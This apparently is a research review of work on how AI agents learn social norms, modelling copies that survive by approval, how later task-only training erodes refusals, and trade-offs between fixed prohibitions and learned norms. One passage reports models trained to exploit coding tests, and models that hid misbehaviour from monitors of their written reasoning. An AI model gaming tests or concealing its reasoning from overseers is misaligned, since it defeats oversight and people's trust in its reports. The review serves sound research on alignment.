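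Persistent disagreement doesn't refute the axiom, since nobody has debated under ideal conditions. But an assistant released next year will work among people who disagree now, so the four principles are useful whether or not the axiom is true. Deciding who sets the limits is harder. In their earlier paper, Leibo and colleagues make the provider of the underlying model responsible for basic safety and let communities adapt the rest. They acknowledge that an extremist network could then instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and they offer no general rule for when the provider should intervene. They also want feedback systems that get stronger when a powerful AI tries to manipulate them, but they don't explain how to build such systems.

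### Why copies of an agent should not all act alike

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how approval and disapproval affect an AI when they determine which copies survive. The model follows a "lineage", a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, someone urgently requests a document, and each copy either sends it or withholds it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action each produce a fixed number of new copies, and the rest produce none.

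Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and proper conduct in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Suppose the lineage starts with 1,000 copies and each successful copy leaves two copies in the next generation. Over ten generations, eight of which reward the task, an 80/20 split multiplies the lineage by 1.6 in each of those eight and by 0.4 in each of the other two, leaving about 6,900 copies. With a 95/5 split, the factors are 1.9 and 0.1, leaving about 1,700.

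If p is how often the environment rewards the task and f is the share of copies that choose it, the wrong split reduces log growth per generation by

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the 95/5 split, it equals 0.8 ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05), or about 0.14. In a typical generation, the lineage therefore falls about 13% further behind one with the right split.

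| Share choosing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Log growth lost per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 65% | 59% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 68% | 0 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 80% | unlimited, as the lineage dies out |

The split works like spreading savings across investments, and it helps only because all the copies face the same risk. If each customer judged her own copy independently, the lineage would do best by always choosing the task. If the copies shared a common outcome in half of all generations, the best split would be 88/12. The result therefore applies best to events that affect every copy at once, such as a sudden change in what the public will accept.

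### Learning how often people reward an act

Designers rarely know these percentages in advance. One option is to give the task and the rule fixed weights and let the agent compare them. But Brennan and colleagues show that if the agent gives the task any weight at all, a sufficiently urgent request will almost always get it to break the rule and send a document that it should never share.

Brennan and colleagues propose instead an agent that counts how often people have rewarded a task. If a situation has come up n times and people rewarded the task k times, the agent chooses the task with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). After ten requests for confidential files, none of which people wanted it to grant, the probability that it grants the next one is 1/12. The formula doesn't include urgency, so a more urgent request doesn't change the probability. They call this process socialization when people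 supply the rewards.

In a simulation with 144 situations, the best fixed weights lost 0.074 in log growth per generation. The counting agent lost 0.005 after 20,000 generations, though it needed about nine encounters with each situation to overtake them. The simulation compared the counting agent with one simple formula, not with modern language models, whose training lets them weigh a task differently in different situations.

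### What later training undoes

Suppose the agent has received 100 requests for confidential files, and people wanted it to refuse every one. Its developer then trains it further in an environment that rewards only completed tasks. After n more requests, the probability that it sends the file is (n + 1)/(n + 102). This reaches one half when n = 100, so undoing the habit of refusing takes as many requests as forming it did.

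The first violation comes much sooner. If someone checks one copy at each request, a violation becomes more likely than not after 12 requests. With 1,000 earlier lessons from people, the habit takes 1,000 requests to reverse, but the first violation is likely within 37. When many copies work at once, somebody will probably see a violation even earlier.

An agent that forgets is easier to corrupt. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that moves its probability a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. Seven task-only requests can reverse its habit, however long people have trained it.

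Forgetting is useful, however, when norms change, as they normally do in Oudeyer's niche. An agent that remembers everything and has seen people disapprove of an act 1,000 times will need about 1,000 approvals to learn that they have really changed their minds. The same number applies to bad training, because the agent can't distinguish it from a real change in norms. Brennan and colleagues recommend that people keep deciding which copies survive after release. This would keep a forgetful agent up to date, but only while people continue to supervise it.

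They also tested small neural networks. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, and others learned by reinforcement to repeat rewarded actions. Some trained only on the newest observation, while others also revisited their whole history. After 20,000 generations with human rewards, all went through task-only training.

| Network | Log growth lost before task-only training | Violations after task-only training |
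|---|---|---|
| Predicts, whole history | 0.001 | 12% after 21 exposures per situation |
| Predicts, newest only | 0.13 | over 97% after 3.5 exposures |
| Reinforcement, whole history | 1.1 | almost none after 21 exposures |
| Reinforcement, newest only | 1.3 | 100% after 10 exposures |

The reinforcement network that kept its history resisted bad training best, but only because it had become rigid. It almost always chose whichever action was rewarded more often, even where people were divided. Only the prediction network with a full history learned the human trade-offs and mostly kept them.

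The experiment also tested the networks on tasks up to twice as valuable as any in their training, in situations where people never reward the task. At the highest values, the prediction networks broke the rule 8% to 9% of the time and the reinforcement networks 69% to 83%. Another prediction network, given an explicit signal marking the forbidden situations, broke it 43% of the time. Such a signal evidently doesn't guarantee that a network will follow the rule in unfamiliar situations. These networks had only two or three inputs. Brennan and colleagues have proposed a similar experiment on a language model but have not yet run it.

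### Learned norms and fixed prohibitions

A developer could instead build in a prohibition that no experience can change. Brennan and colleagues compare this prohibition with two learners, one that starts with no opinion and one that starts with a belief that the act is wrong, as strong as if it had already made about 10,000 observations. The table covers 139 encounters with one situation. Its second and third columns assume that people never reward the act, while the last column assumes that the developer was mistaken and people reward it 5% of the time.

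| Starting point | Expected violations by one copy | Chance that 100 copies commit none | Chance that 100 copies survive a mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 4.5 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| Strong belief | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

If one violation would end the whole deployment, prohibiting the behavior is the only safe option, provided that the rule is right, but an AI that always obeys a wrong rule can't discover the error. Whether to prohibit a behavior or let the AI learn the norm therefore depends on how much harm a violation would do and how sure the developer is of the rule. A ban on helping to make a nerve agent is justified because a violation could do great harm and the rule is clearly right. A joke in a meeting does little harm, and a developer has little reason to be sure that a ban is right, so an assistant would do better to learn from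 its colleagues which jokes they enjoy.

The last column also assumes that a copy that refuses a rewarded task leaves no successors. This is harsh, since customers often forgive an assistant for being too cautious. If cautious copies still leave some successors, never performing the act can be best for the lineage even if people occasionally reward it. The agent can then obey the rule strictly and still drop it if the evidence changes enough.

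### Human ratings and written principles

Developers already use human judgment to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles, and an AI system produces much of the feedback by evaluating answers against them.

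Human ratings may convey a company's norms instead of the raters' own. Leibo and colleagues compare raters to jurors, because a company can give them detailed instructions and ask them to apply its standards. Written rules at least make those standards easier for outsiders to read and dispute. Leibo and colleagues expect such rules to work well for broad bans, such as a ban on obscenity, and less well for details that depend on context. They think the best systems will combine written rules with learning from feedback.

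Brennan and colleagues add that neither method necessarily produces a split that matches human rewards. A model that maximises predicted ratings may always give the answer that most people prefer, which is often what a user wants. Someone who asks how to address a judge, for example, would not want the less popular answer one time in five.

Both methods rely on judgments collected during training, which may differ from those of the people who later use the system. Socialization could continue during use, which would help the system adapt when norms change, but users can also teach it bad habits. In 2016, a group of users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive language. Leibo and colleagues suggest checking whether users are trustworthy and testing each new norm before the system acts on it. Testing takes time, though, so the system would lag behind changes in norms.

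Recent experiments show that flawed feedback can cause problems under any of these methods. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to exploit coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. In the same year, Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong enough pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Brennan and colleagues' model excludes this possibility by assuming that the agent can't influence or deceive its evaluators.

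### Rewarded and right

Even honest and accurate rewards don't make an act right. Suppose people approve of sending a private document in 80% of cases because 80% of those who ask are entitled to see it. An agent that matched this rate by sending the document 80% of the time would refuse some people who were entitled to it and send it to some who were not. A good assistant would check who was asking, then always send the document to people entitled to it and never to anyone else. If it couldn't tell, it could ask a colleague. Brennan and colleagues' agents can't ask, because they can only act or refuse.

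People can also reward the wrong thing. Leibo and colleagues point out that slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women get unrewarding office chores more often than men do, and agree to do them more often. An assistant that learned from such an office might correctly learn the local norm and ask a woman to take the minutes, and the women there would have good reason to complain.

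The norms an AI learns also depend on whose approval counts. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward frequency need not represent everyone equally. A company's paying customers might give most of the feedback, and a model's training text already over-represents some cultures.

A companion chatbot that learns from one person has an even narrower environment. If the user tries out racist jokes and the chatbot joins in, the user may conclude that other people find them acceptable. Leibo and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot should represent the norms of the wider society as well as its user's, and gently point out when a remark could hurt someone. The chatbot would then be teaching norms as well as learning them, so its developer would have to decide which norms are appropriate for it to teach.

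### Is human-likeness the right aim?

A machine that learned to behave like people could pick up favouritism, or a habit of blaming others for its mistakes. This is a good reason not to copy human behaviour wholesale, but a weaker objection to teaching a machine about human norms. A foreign diplomat can learn when her hosts expect a gift without coming to think that gifts should influence policy. Similarly, an assistant needs to know how an office works, including its bad habits, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

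We also can't infer how AI systems will affect a society from how well they imitate people, Guilbeault and colleagues argue. A chatbot that behaved exactly like a polite person could still talk to millions of people at once, so a small bias that would hardly matter in one person could shift a norm across a whole country.

Goldfeder and colleagues rejected human-like intelligence as too limited a target, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to it for economic reasons. In a 2022 essay he warned of a "Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. A machine that imitates workers can replace them, which weakens their bargaining power and concentrates wealth and power among those who control the machines. People's work tends to become more valuable when machines instead do what people can't. Brynjolfsson thought technologists, businesses and policymakers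 all had too much incentive to build machines that imitate workers.

His objection is mainly about which jobs machines do. A system that helps a nurse by monitoring twenty patients' heart rates at once does something no nurse can, but it still has to alert the right person, with the right urgency, and without interrupting her at the wrong time. The social knowledge this requires makes the system more helpful to the nurse, but it would also make her easier for the hospital to replace. Teaching machines human norms therefore does not by itself avoid the trap.
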